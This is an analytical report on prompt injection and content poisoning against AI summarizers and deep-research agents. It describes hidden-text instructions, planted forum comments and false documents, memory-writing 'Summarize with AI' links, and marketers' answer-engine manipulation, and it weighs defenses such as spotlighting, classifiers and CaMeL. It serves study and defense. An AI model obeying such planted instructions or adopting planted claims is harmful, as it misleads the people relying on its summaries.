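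Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the 319-page June card, reports that attacks on software that writes code succeeded 0.41% of the time when attackers adjusted their attempts as they went, compared with 2.09% against an earlier model, Opus 4.8. This fivefold improvement suggests that the rates from 2025 are well out of date. However, Anthropic allowed 200 attempts in each scenario. If 0.41% is the chance of success for each attempt, and if attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 of them would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since an email that fails once will probably fail again, but attackers can send a department a great many emails.

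The tests also cover tasks other than summarizing. The September card divides its injection tests into coding, using a computer and using a web browser. The usual worry in such tasks is that the software will do something it should not, such as sending out a password. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that Anthropic's November card again treats injection as a risk of agentic systems, meaning those that take actions. A model that has learned not to send passwords to strangers may well be better at ignoring hidden instructions in general, including those that alter a summary, but the rates for coding do not measure this.

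### Looking for the hidden text

Some defenses rely on the fact that the instructions are hidden. ReversingLabs quotes Steve Wilson, who leads a project on AI security at OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses. Wilson advises having security software first check whether an email contains a large amount of text that its recipient cannot see, because it is hard to decide whether a sentence is a malicious instruction. The hidden text in Gibney's email would have been obvious to such a check, since it made up nearly half of the total. Gibney recommends passing the model only the text that the user sees.

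A check for invisible text has to run before a file is converted to plain text, because hidden text can look like any other sentence after the conversion. DSIT's Redbox converted every file to plain text before the model read it. Checking for invisible text would also miss the disguise that Li and colleagues used, in which the reader sees words in the right place but the software reads different ones.

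A more thorough method is to take an image of each page and have software read the text from it, so that the model gets only what a person would see. Collu and colleagues think this would stop hidden text of any kind, though it would introduce reading errors and lose detail in charts and pictures, but they did not test it. Their attacks worked nearly every time on ChatPDF, a service that extracts text from PDFs with its own software before passing it to OpenAI's models. Changing the extraction software helps only if the new software leaves out the hidden text.

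None of these checks work when the instruction is in plain view, such as in a footnote on page 43 of a document that nobody will open.

### Marking, ranking and filtering

Other defenses apply to both visible and hidden instructions. The simplest is spotlighting, which marks the source text. The developer surrounds the text with special symbols, or inserts them throughout, and tells the model not to treat the marked text as instructions. Marking adds almost no overhead and needs no retraining. However, a model may go by how the text sounds rather than by the marks, as Ye and colleagues found with labels.

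Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by where they come from. They show it many conversations containing conflicting instructions from the developer, the user and a retrieved document, and reward it for obeying the developer first and the user second, and for ignoring the document's instructions. This training may explain why GPT-5.4 did so much better than GPT-4o-mini, but Li and colleagues did not investigate the cause. Collu and colleagues note that the commercial products they attacked in 2025 probably already had such defenses, and argue that people soon find ways around each new one.

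A third approach uses a *classifier*, a separate model that reads each incoming document and flags those that seem to contain instructions. Its weakness is false alarms. Suppose the trade department's classifier wrongly flags 1% of honest documents, and the system reads 140 of them every morning. The official would get about 28 false alarms in a month of 20 working days. If the department also receives one real attack that month and the classifier catches it, 28 of the 29 alarms will be false, and she may have stopped looking at them by the time the real one arrives. The developer can make the classifier less sensitive, but then it will miss more attacks. The classifier is also a model that reads untrusted text, and Collu and colleagues warn that an attacker can target it too.

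Developers can combine these methods, but even together they give no guarantee.

### CaMeL and its limit

Some engineers instead assume the model will sometimes be fooled and design the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little harm. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two models and an ordinary program that controls both.

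Suppose the official asks the system to find the importer's email, take the proposed meeting time from it and send that time to the minister's private secretary. One model reads only her request and turns it into a short program with those three steps. Another model reads the email and fills in the meeting time, but it cannot send anything or add a step. The controlling program carries out the steps and records where each piece of information came from. Before anything leaves the department, it checks that record against rules written by people, such as a rule that internal documents may go only to internal addresses.

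A hidden instruction to forward the department's negotiating position to an outsider would fail because the model that reads the email cannot send messages, and the model that planned the steps never received the instruction. This protection is much stronger than a mark or a classifier because it does not rely on either model to detect or resist the instruction. It provides part of the protection that a parameterized query gives a database, since outside text can no longer change what the system does.

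A hidden instruction can still change what the system writes. If the official asks for a summary of the email, the program includes a step to summarize it, and the model that carries out that step has to read the hidden instruction along with the rest of the email. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of an email whose summary differs from its content. CaMeL protects actions and the movement of data. Gibney's false €46,200 would pass through it without breaking any of its rules, because the official asked for a summary and the system delivered one to her.

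CaMeL therefore does little for a system that only writes text, as do the limits on a model's powers that David C favors. CaMeL would still be worth having in a system that can also send emails or open confidential files. It might be hard to use with a deep-research agent, which cannot easily set its steps in advance.

A department can protect some of the text by having the model fill in specific fields instead of writing freely. If the model extracts an amount from an invoice, ordinary software can compare it with the purchase order and stop if the two differ. No similar check exists for a sentence such as "on balance, the minister should settle."

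### Adaptive attackers, full inboxes and readers who check

Most of these experiments used a fixed instruction, but a determined outsider would keep trying after one failure. Collu and colleagues failed with dozens of variants when they first tried to prevent Claude Sonnet 4 from writing a review. They then studied published information about an earlier Claude model and wrote a new version, which worked in all 40 trials. Li and colleagues found that wording mattered more than anything else they varied. With Gemini 3 Flash, the most effective wording almost completely controlled the score, while weaker ones had much less effect. A low success rate for one fixed instruction may therefore reflect a weak instruction more than a resistant model.

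Laboratory attackers also have advantages that real ones lack. Collu and colleagues could read every review that their hidden text produced and then revise the text. An importer who writes to a trade ministry never sees the minister's note, and may not know which model wrote it or whether the ministry uses one. But this ignorance gives the ministry only limited protection. When the researchers prepared papers to work against three products at once, the papers prevented every review by two of them and 43% of reviews by the third.

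Results in a real inbox are harder to predict. Gibney's summarizer read one email at a time, with no other material to contradict it. The system in the minister's office reads 140 items and keeps 22, so it may discard the poisoned email before summarizing anything. If it keeps the email, it may also have the original invoice or an earlier message with the right amount. But an instruction in one email might also affect how the model treats the other 21 items, which could be worse than a single false figure. None of the experiments described here measured either effect. Wilson has not seen evidence that hidden instructions have become a routine, large-scale technique in email attacks.

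The experiments also end with the model's output, before anyone acts on it. Collu and colleagues assume a reviewer who barely reads the paper and relies almost entirely on what the model writes, so altering the review effectively alters the decision. Other readers would be harder to mislead. An accounts clerk would probably question an invoice for five times the expected amount, and anyone who opened Gibney's altered email would have seen the real amount in ordinary type.

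## Laboratory tests of false claims planted in web research

Defenses against hidden instructions do little against planted claims, which are ordinary, visible text. Researchers test planted claims much as they test hidden instructions, by running a system on the same question with and without the false text. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran this test on systems that answer short questions from a fixed collection. They got the false answer they wanted about 90% of the time by adding five texts per question to a database of millions.

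A deep-research agent is a harder target in some ways. An outsider can publish a web page but cannot make a search engine return it, and never sees the search terms the agent writes. Most of the pages the agent reads are also written in good faith. Experiments in 2026 tested how often a false claim still reaches the final report.

### Comments on pages that anyone can edit

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, asked how much an outsider could achieve by adding a comment to an existing page. Their attacker can only post on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia and run ordinary searches to see which pages come up. The attacker does not control the search engine or the model, or know exactly what the user will ask.

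The attack would fail if agents rarely read pages with user-generated content, so the researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google's search results and wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini. The topics were mostly consumer matters, such as canceling a broadband contract, brunch in Detroit, and dating apps for divorced men over 50. User-generated content made up between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and a single page could appear for up to 48% of the questions on a topic. One comment on such a page could therefore reach many people who ask about the subject in different ways, without the attacker having to guess their wording.

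The researchers tested the effect of a planted comment without posting one on the real web. Their software sat between each agent and the search engine. When the search engine returned a chosen page, the software added about 13 words promoting a product or service that does not exist, then passed the altered result to the agent. If the page did not come up, the software changed nothing, so whether the agent saw the claim still depended on the search engine.

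With one altered page per topic, Co-STORM retrieved that page for 60.6% of the questions and named the invented product in 50.6% of the reports for those questions. No report named the product unless the agent had retrieved an altered page, so 30.7% of all Co-STORM's reports named it (0.606 × 0.506).

| Agent | Altered pages per topic | Exposure | Mention, given exposure | Mention, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
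| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Co-STORM | 3 | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 3 | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 3 | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |

Zhang and colleagues summarize their results with a range of 38% to 51%, which matches how often assistants mentioned the false claim once exposed to it, in tests with a single altered page. Treating that range as the attacker's overall chance of success would overstate the danger, since the overall rates for one page are 22% to 37%.

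The agents must also have adopted the planted recommendation less often than the table shows, because the researchers counted any report that contained the invented name, whatever it said about the product. A report that said some broadband customers had turned to a made-up cancellation service counted the same as one that presented a made-up dating app as the top choice for men over 50. The study does not report how much lower the adoption rate was.

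Some subjects were easier to poison than others. Once exposed to the planted content, Co-STORM and STORM named a fake roadside-assistance company in at least two-thirds of their reports, while no agent named a fake cryptocurrency in more than 30%. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that an unfamiliar breakdown service fits naturally into a discussion of such services, while an unknown currency arouses more suspicion. For weight-loss supplements, few forum pages appeared in the search results for more than one question, probably because health authorities and similar sites filled the results, leaving no data void.

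In these tests the agents mostly saw short search previews instead of whole pages, because Reddit blocks simple downloads. A 13-word addition is a large part of a 25-word preview, so the researchers ran another test in which the agents received full Reddit threads with a longer planted passage at the end. The passage made up less than 4% of everything the agents retrieved, yet the exposed reports still named the product 30% to 53% of the time.

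After a draft of the paper became public and forum moderators reported real attempts of this kind, the researchers added a test on medical supplements. They adapted 460 questions from Reddit posts, mostly about substances that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved, and simulated an attacker promoting a compound that does not exist. Co-STORM retrieved the altered text for 99 questions and named the compound in 46 reports. That is 10% of the total, which is still high for reports on substances people swallow or inject. When Co-STORM retrieved the altered text, it named the compound 46% of the time, close to the 51% in the main test. The overall rate was lower than in the main test mainly because Co-STORM retrieved the altered text less often, since these questions were more varied and did not keep leading to the same pages.

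The study has two large gaps. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, which dates from July 2024 and was among the easiest models to influence in Li and colleagues' tests of hidden instructions, so a newer model might be harder to mislead. They also could not attack a commercial product from start to finish, because companies run these searches on their own servers, where outsiders cannot alter the results. Posting false claims on the live web could have misled real people.

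On the same 176 questions, two commercial products differed in how often they cited user-generated pages. Such pages made up 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and three of OpenAI's Deep Research's 748 (0.4%). The difference is large enough to interest a buyer, but it may reflect what each product cites more than what it reads. An agent can take a claim from a forum thread and cite a different page for it, or cite nothing.

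### Blocking sites, filtering text and comparing reports

The simplest defense is to block sites that the public can write to. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them, Co-STORM read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and did not search further to make up the difference. An AI grader scored the reports 4.26 out of 5, down from 4.30. The researchers nevertheless conclude that none of the defenses they tried stops the attack without making the reports worse. They argue that the grader mainly rewards good writing, so its scores would barely fall if the reports lost first-hand advice.

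That may be true, but the loss was too small for the researchers to measure, so it is a weak argument against the defense. Forums may well be the best source on brunch in Detroit, but a trade department could probably do without them in a note on tile tariffs. The stronger objection is that a block covers only the sites on the list, so it would not stop a planted claim on a hacked news site or on a website that the tile makers' association owns.

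A second defense is to filter out odd-looking text. Software can score a passage by its *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely each successive word is, according to a language model. Discarding high-scoring text removed the near-gibberish that some earlier attacks relied on. But Zhang and colleagues compared 300 forum snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones and found that the planted text made the snippets slightly more fluent. A filter set to remove clumsy writing would therefore discard real people's posts and keep the poisoned ones. Reversing the filter would not help much, because given one snippet of each kind, the best of the three scores they tried would identify the poisoned one only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

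A department could also screen pages with a second model, as it might for hidden instructions. The researchers calculated that this would take 7% to 11% more calls to the model if it screened only user-generated pages and 33% to 61% more if it screened everything, but they did not test how well it would work. People also post unpaid product recommendations on forums, and a screening model would have to tell these from the fakes.

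The last defense Zhang and colleagues examined is to compare the finished report with one written without the planted text. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, Co-STORM's poisoned reports scored 0.86 against clean reports on the same question. Clean reports on different questions within a topic scored only 0.72 against each other. The researchers conclude that a poisoned report looks at least as normal as a clean one. This comparison favors the attacker, because two answers to the same question should resemble each other more than answers to different questions do. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been fairer. The conclusion is probably still right, since a planted recommendation may change only a sentence or two in a report of about 500 words. The defense also requires a report known to be clean, which a department doesn't have.

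### From a mention to an adopted conclusion

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, set a stricter standard for success. They counted a report as a success only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own, and did not count reports that quoted the conclusion, attributed it to someone or refuted it. An AI judge scored the reports and agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

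Zhu and colleagues studied what happens when an agent comes across a credible-looking false document, whether or not an attacker wrote it. They took 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark, had a model invent one false conclusion for each, and checked by hand that every conclusion was false. One conclusion credited a chemistry program with a feature it does not have. They then generated 5,933 documents supporting these conclusions. The documents ranged in style from research paper to social media post, and the institutions named as their sources varied in prestige.

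The tests used two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. Without false documents, none of the agents' reports reached the false conclusions. With one false document per task, an average of 54.7% did. The zero rate is unsurprising, because an agent is very unlikely to invent the same nonexistent feature on its own, but it establishes that the documents caused the adoptions.

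Documents beyond the first added little. Adoption peaked at 61.0% with three documents and was 58.3% with five. It should have kept rising if the agents had counted every copy as fresh confirmation. Apparently, the first document had already produced most of the effect.

Timing mattered far more. The researchers varied when up to three false documents first appeared. Adoption averaged 40.5% when they came with the first search and 44.2% when they came up during later searches. It reached 85.5% when they arrived after the last search, just before the agent wrote its report, probably because the agent did no further reading that could dilute or contradict them. An outsider can seldom control the timing this way, but a false claim could still arrive late by accident. This could happen in the minister's office if an email from the importer came in at twenty past nine and the official added it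 to a note that the system had almost finished.

The agents also responded to appearances. Documents attributed to prestigious institutions led to adoption in 61.0% of tasks, compared with 57.7% for middling institutions and 46.2% for obscure ones. The style of the document made a larger difference:

| Style of the false document | Average adoption |
|---|---|
| Research paper | 61.0% |
| Blog | 53.0% |
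| News article | 44.0% |
| Social media post | 37.5% |

Oddly, blogs were more effective than news articles, and the study does not explain why. The institutions were invented, some with names borrowed from real universities, so an agent that looked them up could have found reasons for doubt. The documents' position in the search results made almost no difference, which suggests that moving a doubtful page down the list would not protect the reader.

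Zhu and colleagues could not alter the web searches of Gemini Deep Research, so they gave it the false documents as files and left its web search on. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of tasks with one document and 54% with three. With three documents, the prestige of the source affected it much more than it affected the open-source agents, and adoption fell from 54% for prestigious institutions to 8% for obscure ones. Papers were again the most effective format, at 54%, and social media posts the least, at 28%. A file supplied by the user warrants some trust, so these figures are a poor guide to how often an agent would adopt claims from planted web pages. They are more relevant to an official who attaches a lobbyist's submission and asks for a summary of the issue.

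The overall adoption rate, like the mention rate, is the product of two rates. In tests with up to three documents, WebThinker running on Intern-S1-Pro retrieved at least one false document in 72% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 76% of those, for an overall rate of 55%. On Qwen3.5-397B, it retrieved one in 98% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 51% of those, for an overall rate of 50%. The overall rates are close because the Qwen version retrieved false documents more often but was less likely to adopt their conclusion when it did.

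The 54.7% figure is closer to a measure of how often agents adopt a false claim after seeing it than to a forecast of how often an attack would succeed. Zhu and colleagues put their documents directly into the pool of results that the agents drew on, and exposure ranged from 72% to 98% across the six combinations of agent and model. On the open web, an outsider would first have to get a page into the search engine's results, and the study did not measure how often that would work.

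### Why agents adopt claims that their models can reject

The most puzzling result is that DeepSeek-V4 Pro, running inside WebThinker, adopted the false conclusion in 60% of tasks, even though it had judged every one of the documents misleading when asked about them directly. Before the tests, five models with access to web search examined each document, and the researchers kept only those that all five judged misleading. Three of the five, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro, later ran the agents.

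The researchers rewrote any document that a model accepted and discarded it if the rewriting failed. The unanimous verdict therefore shows that models could detect these particular falsehoods, but not that they catch every falsehood.

The likely explanation is that checking a document and researching a question are different tasks. A checker has to decide whether one document's main claim is true, so it searches for confirmation and finds none. A research agent has to answer a question from many pages, and it may not check whether each one is true. By the time it writes the report, the false claim may be one line in its notes, without anything that might have raised doubts. In the runs that Zhu and colleagues inspected, WebThinker stored false evidence early and reused it when writing.

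*DRNOISE* (2026) supports this explanation with results from newer models. The researchers wrote 100 questions that an agent could answer only by combining several records. One question asked which supplier held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and had delivered all three of its March shipments on time. They then left all the true records in place and added one ordinary-looking document that named the wrong supplier. Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 96% to 26%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 82% to 16%.

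GPT-5.4 could see through the false documents. In a follow-up, the researchers gave it all the relevant records at once, along with the false document, and it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. When it had to search for the records itself, it answered only 12 correctly. The false document cut its average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of questions for which it found a complete set of records from 45% to 16%.

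Stopping early only partly explains the failures. In two of the three failed runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent had already retrieved evidence that refuted the false answer but gave that answer anyway. The three runs were hand-picked, so they cannot show how common this is.

The test was hard on the agents because only the false document stated an answer outright. When the researchers replaced some of the true records with a report that gave the right answer directly, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63. A busy human analyst might also trust a trade magazine's review over a pile of delivery logs. But ministerial briefings often draw on similar sources. For example, the tile makers' association offers a finished conclusion, while the evidence against it is scattered across customs data and company accounts.

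### Telling the agent to check

If the models can spot false documents when asked, asking them to check their sources is an obvious defense. Zhu and colleagues tested two versions of it with DeerFlow. In the first, they added an instruction to the user's question telling the agent to treat what it retrieved as unverified until reliable evidence supported it. Adoption of the false claims, which had ranged from 60% to 76% depending on the model, fell to between 37% and 57%. In the second, another agent went through the finished report claim by claim, looked for evidence, and corrected or removed what it could not support. With this checker alone, adoption ranged from 20% to 58%.

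Combining the instruction with the checker worked best for two of the models and reduced adoption to 15% in the better case. For Intern-S1-Pro, adoption was 62% with the combination, slightly worse than with the instruction alone (57%) or the checker alone (58%). The checker searched the same contaminated pool as the first agent, so it could find the false documents again and take them as support. A checker would probably do better with sources that an attacker cannot write to, but these studies did not test that.

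In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify raised GPT-5.4's score only from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two narrower instructions, which told it to distinguish summaries from the underlying records, raised the score to 67 and 64. The researchers acknowledge that the people who wrote those instructions knew what the trap was. The same advice would backfire if an attacker had falsified the underlying records.

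### Steering what the agent looks up next

A false document can also influence what an agent reads next, as Luo and colleagues warned. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The attacker tries to get a whole false or slanted narrative into the agent's report using up to five documents. These may be in the agent's own document store or among web results, where they must outrank real pages to be read.

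The researchers assumed that this attacker cannot see the model, its instructions, how the search works or the user's question. But they wrote a separate set of documents for each question, so the attacker they simulated knew the subject very well. An importer who knows that the trade minister has a ten o'clock call about tiles would be in a similar position.

Pan and colleagues also measured how much of a report the planted narrative had taken over, which a yes-or-no test cannot show. Their metric, PRISM, uses software to extract 30 claims from the report, sort them by type and mark those that match claims in the planted documents. Each claim is weighted by type: 4 for a plain fact, 5 for a recommendation, 6 for a value judgment, 7 for a statement about causes and 8 for a claim that frames the whole subject. The score is the marked claims' share of the total weight. For example, if a report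 makes 20 factual claims and 10 framing claims, and 5 of the framing claims match planted ones, the score is 5 × 8 divided by (20 × 4 + 10 × 8), or 40 out of 160, which is 25%. A simple count would give 5 out of 30, or 17%.

The researchers chose the weights themselves and did not test them on readers. Other weightings changed the scores but not the pattern of results. People agreed with the automatic marking on 94.7% of 300 claims. In a separate sample, they agreed with 92.7% of the labels for claim type, though causal claims were hard to classify. When seven models scored the same ten runs, their average scores ranged from 23.8% to 28.2%, so a difference of a few points between two PRISM scores may not be meaningful.

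The main experiment tested an open-source agent called gpt-researcher, running on OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, on 25 questions. With five planted documents among the web results, the average score was 26.4%. It was 35.1% for questions about future trends, which ministers tend to ask, and 14.2% for questions comparing methods. Each of these two averages covers five questions.

The average was 38.5% on the ten of the 25 questions that the researchers used to compare defenses. If both averages come from the same runs, the other 15 questions averaged only about 18%. The result evidently depends heavily on the choice of questions. Pan and colleagues also describe their web scores as an upper bound, because the simulated search ignored a site's reputation and had no spam filter.

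To test whether planning was to blame, the researchers separated the agent's list of sub-questions from the evidence it then gathered. When they took the lists from runs with one planted document and repeated the evidence-gathering with five, the score stayed at 14.1%. When they took the lists from runs with five planted documents and gathered evidence with only one, the score was 22.8%. With five documents at both stages, it was 29.5%. The slant in the sub-questions did more damage than the amount of false evidence.

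In the tile dispute, an early document would lead the agent to search for how soon the factories will close instead of whether they will. Its later searches would favor pages that present the closures as certain, and the association has probably written several of those.

More rounds of research did not remove the planted material. With three planted documents, scores stayed between 13% and 16% however many rounds the agent ran, but the material changed form. In shallow reports it appeared mainly as openly slanted framing, while in deeper ones it more often appeared as factual statements, such as mechanisms and measurements, which a reader is less likely to recognize as one side's view.

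The defense that Pan and colleagues propose, *root query anchoring*, shows the model the user's original question again whenever it draws conclusions from its reading or writes new sub-questions. On the ten-question subset, this cut the score from 38.5% to 18.3%. It also raised a measure of report quality from 0.50 to 0.62, presumably because the agent stayed closer to the subject. The alternatives they tried reduced the score less: retrieving more documents lowered it to 23.9%, rewording to 24.6%, and a perplexity filter to 29.3%. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that perplexity filters rated planted forum comments as less suspicious than genuine ones. Pan and colleagues were filtering whole documents, however, and with only ten questions the improvement may be partly luck.

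Anchoring also reduced the scores of two other agents, from 15.9% to 6.6% for DeerFlow and from 7.5% to 4.0% for Perplexica. These averages are rough because results varied so much between questions. Without anchoring, both agents scored well below gpt-researcher's 38.5% on the same ten questions. Perplexica's score was probably low because it filters search results more strictly, which left fewer planted documents for the model to read.

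Anchoring keeps an agent on the subject, so it works best against documents that would lead it off topic. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could adapt by staying close to the original question. The association's paper already stays close to the minister's question, so even an agent that never strayed from that question would read it. Anchoring also doesn't limit the influence of any one document, whereas voting over separate passages can do so for short answers.

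## Field evidence of companies steering AI answers

Zhang and colleagues kept their invented products off the live web to avoid misleading people. Companies have a commercial incentive to publish material that steers AI answers in their favor, and in 2026 security researchers, journalists and forum moderators caught some of them trying to do so. This evidence is less conclusive than a laboratory test because it usually shows either an attempt or an odd chatbot answer, and seldom establishes that one caused the other.

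### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the reader's AI assistant with a request already typed in. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that companies had been adding a second request, asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

The second request exploits the assistant's memory feature. Several assistants, including ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, save facts about a user, such as a preference for formal replies, and use them in later conversations. If an assistant saves the claim that a certain software firm is an authority, that claim could bias an answer weeks later, when the user has forgotten clicking the button.

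The link puts the company's sentence into the user's request, so a model trained to rank instructions by their origin would probably treat that sentence as the user's instruction. The effect can also outlast the source, because a line in the assistant's memory stays until someone deletes it.

To find these links, the researchers spent 60 days reviewing email traffic for web addresses that pointed to AI assistants. They counted 50 distinct prompts (the introduction to their report says "over 50") from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, law and business software. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to store a complete sales pitch. Free tools that generate the buttons probably explain why so many unrelated firms used the same tactic.

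Some later accounts got the number of companies wrong. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, gives the total as over 50 companies, apparently confusing companies with prompts. The entry is labeled "AI generated," so this looks like a machine error rather than manipulation. An official who read only the entry would overstate the number of companies by more than half.

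Even the correct count is easy to misread, because it is the number of different prompts, each of which might have gone out in ten emails or a million. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many later answers changed. The researchers say only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier in Copilot.

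The count could also be too low. It covers links sent by email, so it misses buttons that readers found only on the web. The search queries that Microsoft offers to other security teams look for words such as "remember." If the researchers searched the same way, they would have missed attempts with different wording. Their finding that every prompt contained a command of this type would then partly result from their search method.

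Microsoft's account includes an invented story about a chief financial officer who clicks a doctored button and, weeks later, asks an assistant to compare cloud-computing suppliers. The officer then commits millions to the one it recommends, which is also made up. The researchers follow the story with "This isn't a thought experiment." Companies have made real attempts to steer assistants this way, but the contract in the story is fictional.

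### One article about hot dogs

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tried something simpler the same month. He published an article on his little-visited website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself first. The article cited a 2026 South Dakota contest that does not exist. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

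Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above the search results, reproduced Germain's text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, but Gizmodo could not tell whether Claude was better at screening out such claims or just slower to pick them up.

Because the contest was made up, the answers must have come from Germain's article, which makes the stunt nearly as good as a controlled experiment for showing cause. But it tested about the easiest possible case. Google's data showed no measurable search interest in the subject, so presumably nobody had written a page that could compete with Germain's or contradict it. In such a data void, any system that searches the web will almost certainly find the planted page, and only its own assessment of the page can keep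 it from repeating the claims.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried the same thing, publishing a rival article that put herself in first place, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. He suspects that his claim had too much support by then, because it appeared on his own site, in his BBC article and in a few blog posts. The BBC article said the claim was untrue, so if Germain is right, a debunking helped keep the false claim on top. Counting a debunking as support is an even worse error than counting copies as independent confirmation.

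By the time Gizmodo checked, Google's AI Overview said it knew of no prominent technology journalists who were competitive hot-dog eaters. ChatGPT first listed four of the best-known names in the business as hypothetical champions, then, when pressed, traced the story to a single misleading or humorous source. The correction seems to have been narrow, because Google's AI Overview still repeated another story Germain had invented, about traffic police who were brilliant at hula-hooping. Scientific American's host got that result when searching during the interview, after the BBC had published Germain's exposé.

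Germain chose a joke to draw attention to cases he had found in health and finance. A brand of cannabis gummies had got an AI system to describe its products as "free from side effects," which is false. AI answers about hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and about companies that sell gold for retirement accounts came from the companies' own press releases. These cases matter far more than the hot-dog joke, but they are weaker evidence of deliberate steering, because companies were issuing press releases long before chatbots existed. A company whose release turns up in an AI answer may have done nothing new.

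The BBC returned to the subject in May. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the BBC found similar tactics around medical supplements and retirement information, and that Google had updated its spam policy to explicitly mention attempts to manipulate AI answers. Google said the new wording only clarified rules it already enforced. Lily Ray, who had given Germain the original tip, told the BBC that users should assume they are "being manipulated" until better systems exist. Ray advises companies on AI search for a living, and the BBC's examples do not show that most answers are manipulated.

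### From search optimization to GEO

*Generative engine optimization* (GEO) is marketers' term for writing or placing web content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve, cite or repeat it. Some prefer "answer engine optimization" (AEO). The name GEO comes from a 2023 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, which studied how changes to a web page affect its visibility in AI-written answers.

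GEO grew out of search engine optimization (SEO), the older practice of getting pages ranked higher in search results. A high ranking only gives a company the chance to persuade people who click, whereas with GEO its claim can reach readers as the assistant's own statement, without a click. Falling search traffic has also pushed marketers toward GEO. In April 2026 the marketing-software company HubSpot reported that its customers' traffic from search had fallen 27% in a year. Profound, a GEO startup, passed a $1 billion valuation this year.

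Much of GEO is harmless or even helpful. If the tile makers' association puts its main finding at the top of the page and says how many members answered the survey, a briefing system is more likely to summarize it correctly. The association would be deceiving people if it set up three trade-news sites to repeat the finding, or paid strangers to pose as worried factory owners on a forum. An article in which a company ranks ten suppliers and puts itself first is harder to judge. A person who visits the page can see whose website it is and discount the ranking, but someone reading a summary that leaves out the author lacks that clue. Germain told Scientific American that ChatGPT cited such self-rankings in about 44% of cases when people asked for the best of something, but he did not name the study behind the figure, so it deserves little weight.

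### What the search companies allow

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had a rule against planted instructions fairly early. Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) reports that from July 2024 Bing could demote or remove websites that tried to inject prompts into its language models. Microsoft rewrote the guidelines in February 2026 to also cover Copilot's answers. According to Search Engine Journal, the new version accepts GEO by name but warns that it doesn't guarantee citations. It advises website owners to state facts directly, keep each page to one topic and put the essentials near the top, and it forbids text engineered to trigger citations and any interference with the models.

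Google (2026) announced its own guide in May, which treats GEO as ordinary SEO under a new name and tells website owners to write for people. Google partly contradicts Bing's advice by saying that owners don't need to break content into small pieces or write in any special way for AI systems. The guide only mildly discourages fake praise, saying that seeking "inauthentic mentions" across the web "isn't as helpful as it might seem."

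The spam policy is stricter than the guide, which gives advice and sets no penalties of its own. Since May 15, 2026, Google has counted attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search engine as spam, and offending sites may drop in the results or disappear from them. The policy also prohibits hidden text, mass-produced pages that give users little of value, and promotional posts on other people's forums. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) also places the passage on inauthentic mentions in this policy, but that passage is in the guide. Google could therefore penalize a firm that pays for fake recommendations only under one of the policy's broader bans.

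PPC Land doubts that enforcement will come quickly. Google banned sites from renting out their reputation to other publishers in March 2024. It began manual enforcement two months later and was still developing automated detection in 2025. Fake mentions may be harder to detect than rented pages because each can be a single sentence in an ordinary conversation.

These rules also cover only part of what a briefing system reads. Google can demote a website in its own search results, but it has no control over a paper that the tile association emails to the trade department.

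### A supplement forum changes its rules

Forum moderators see fake recommendations more closely than search companies do, because they read the conversations where they appear. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community for people who experiment with supplements and drugs, stopped accepting separate posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides (short chains of amino acids, some of which are approved medicines and others tried only in animals). "Companies are using us for AEO [answer engine optimization]," the moderators wrote, as quoted in 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

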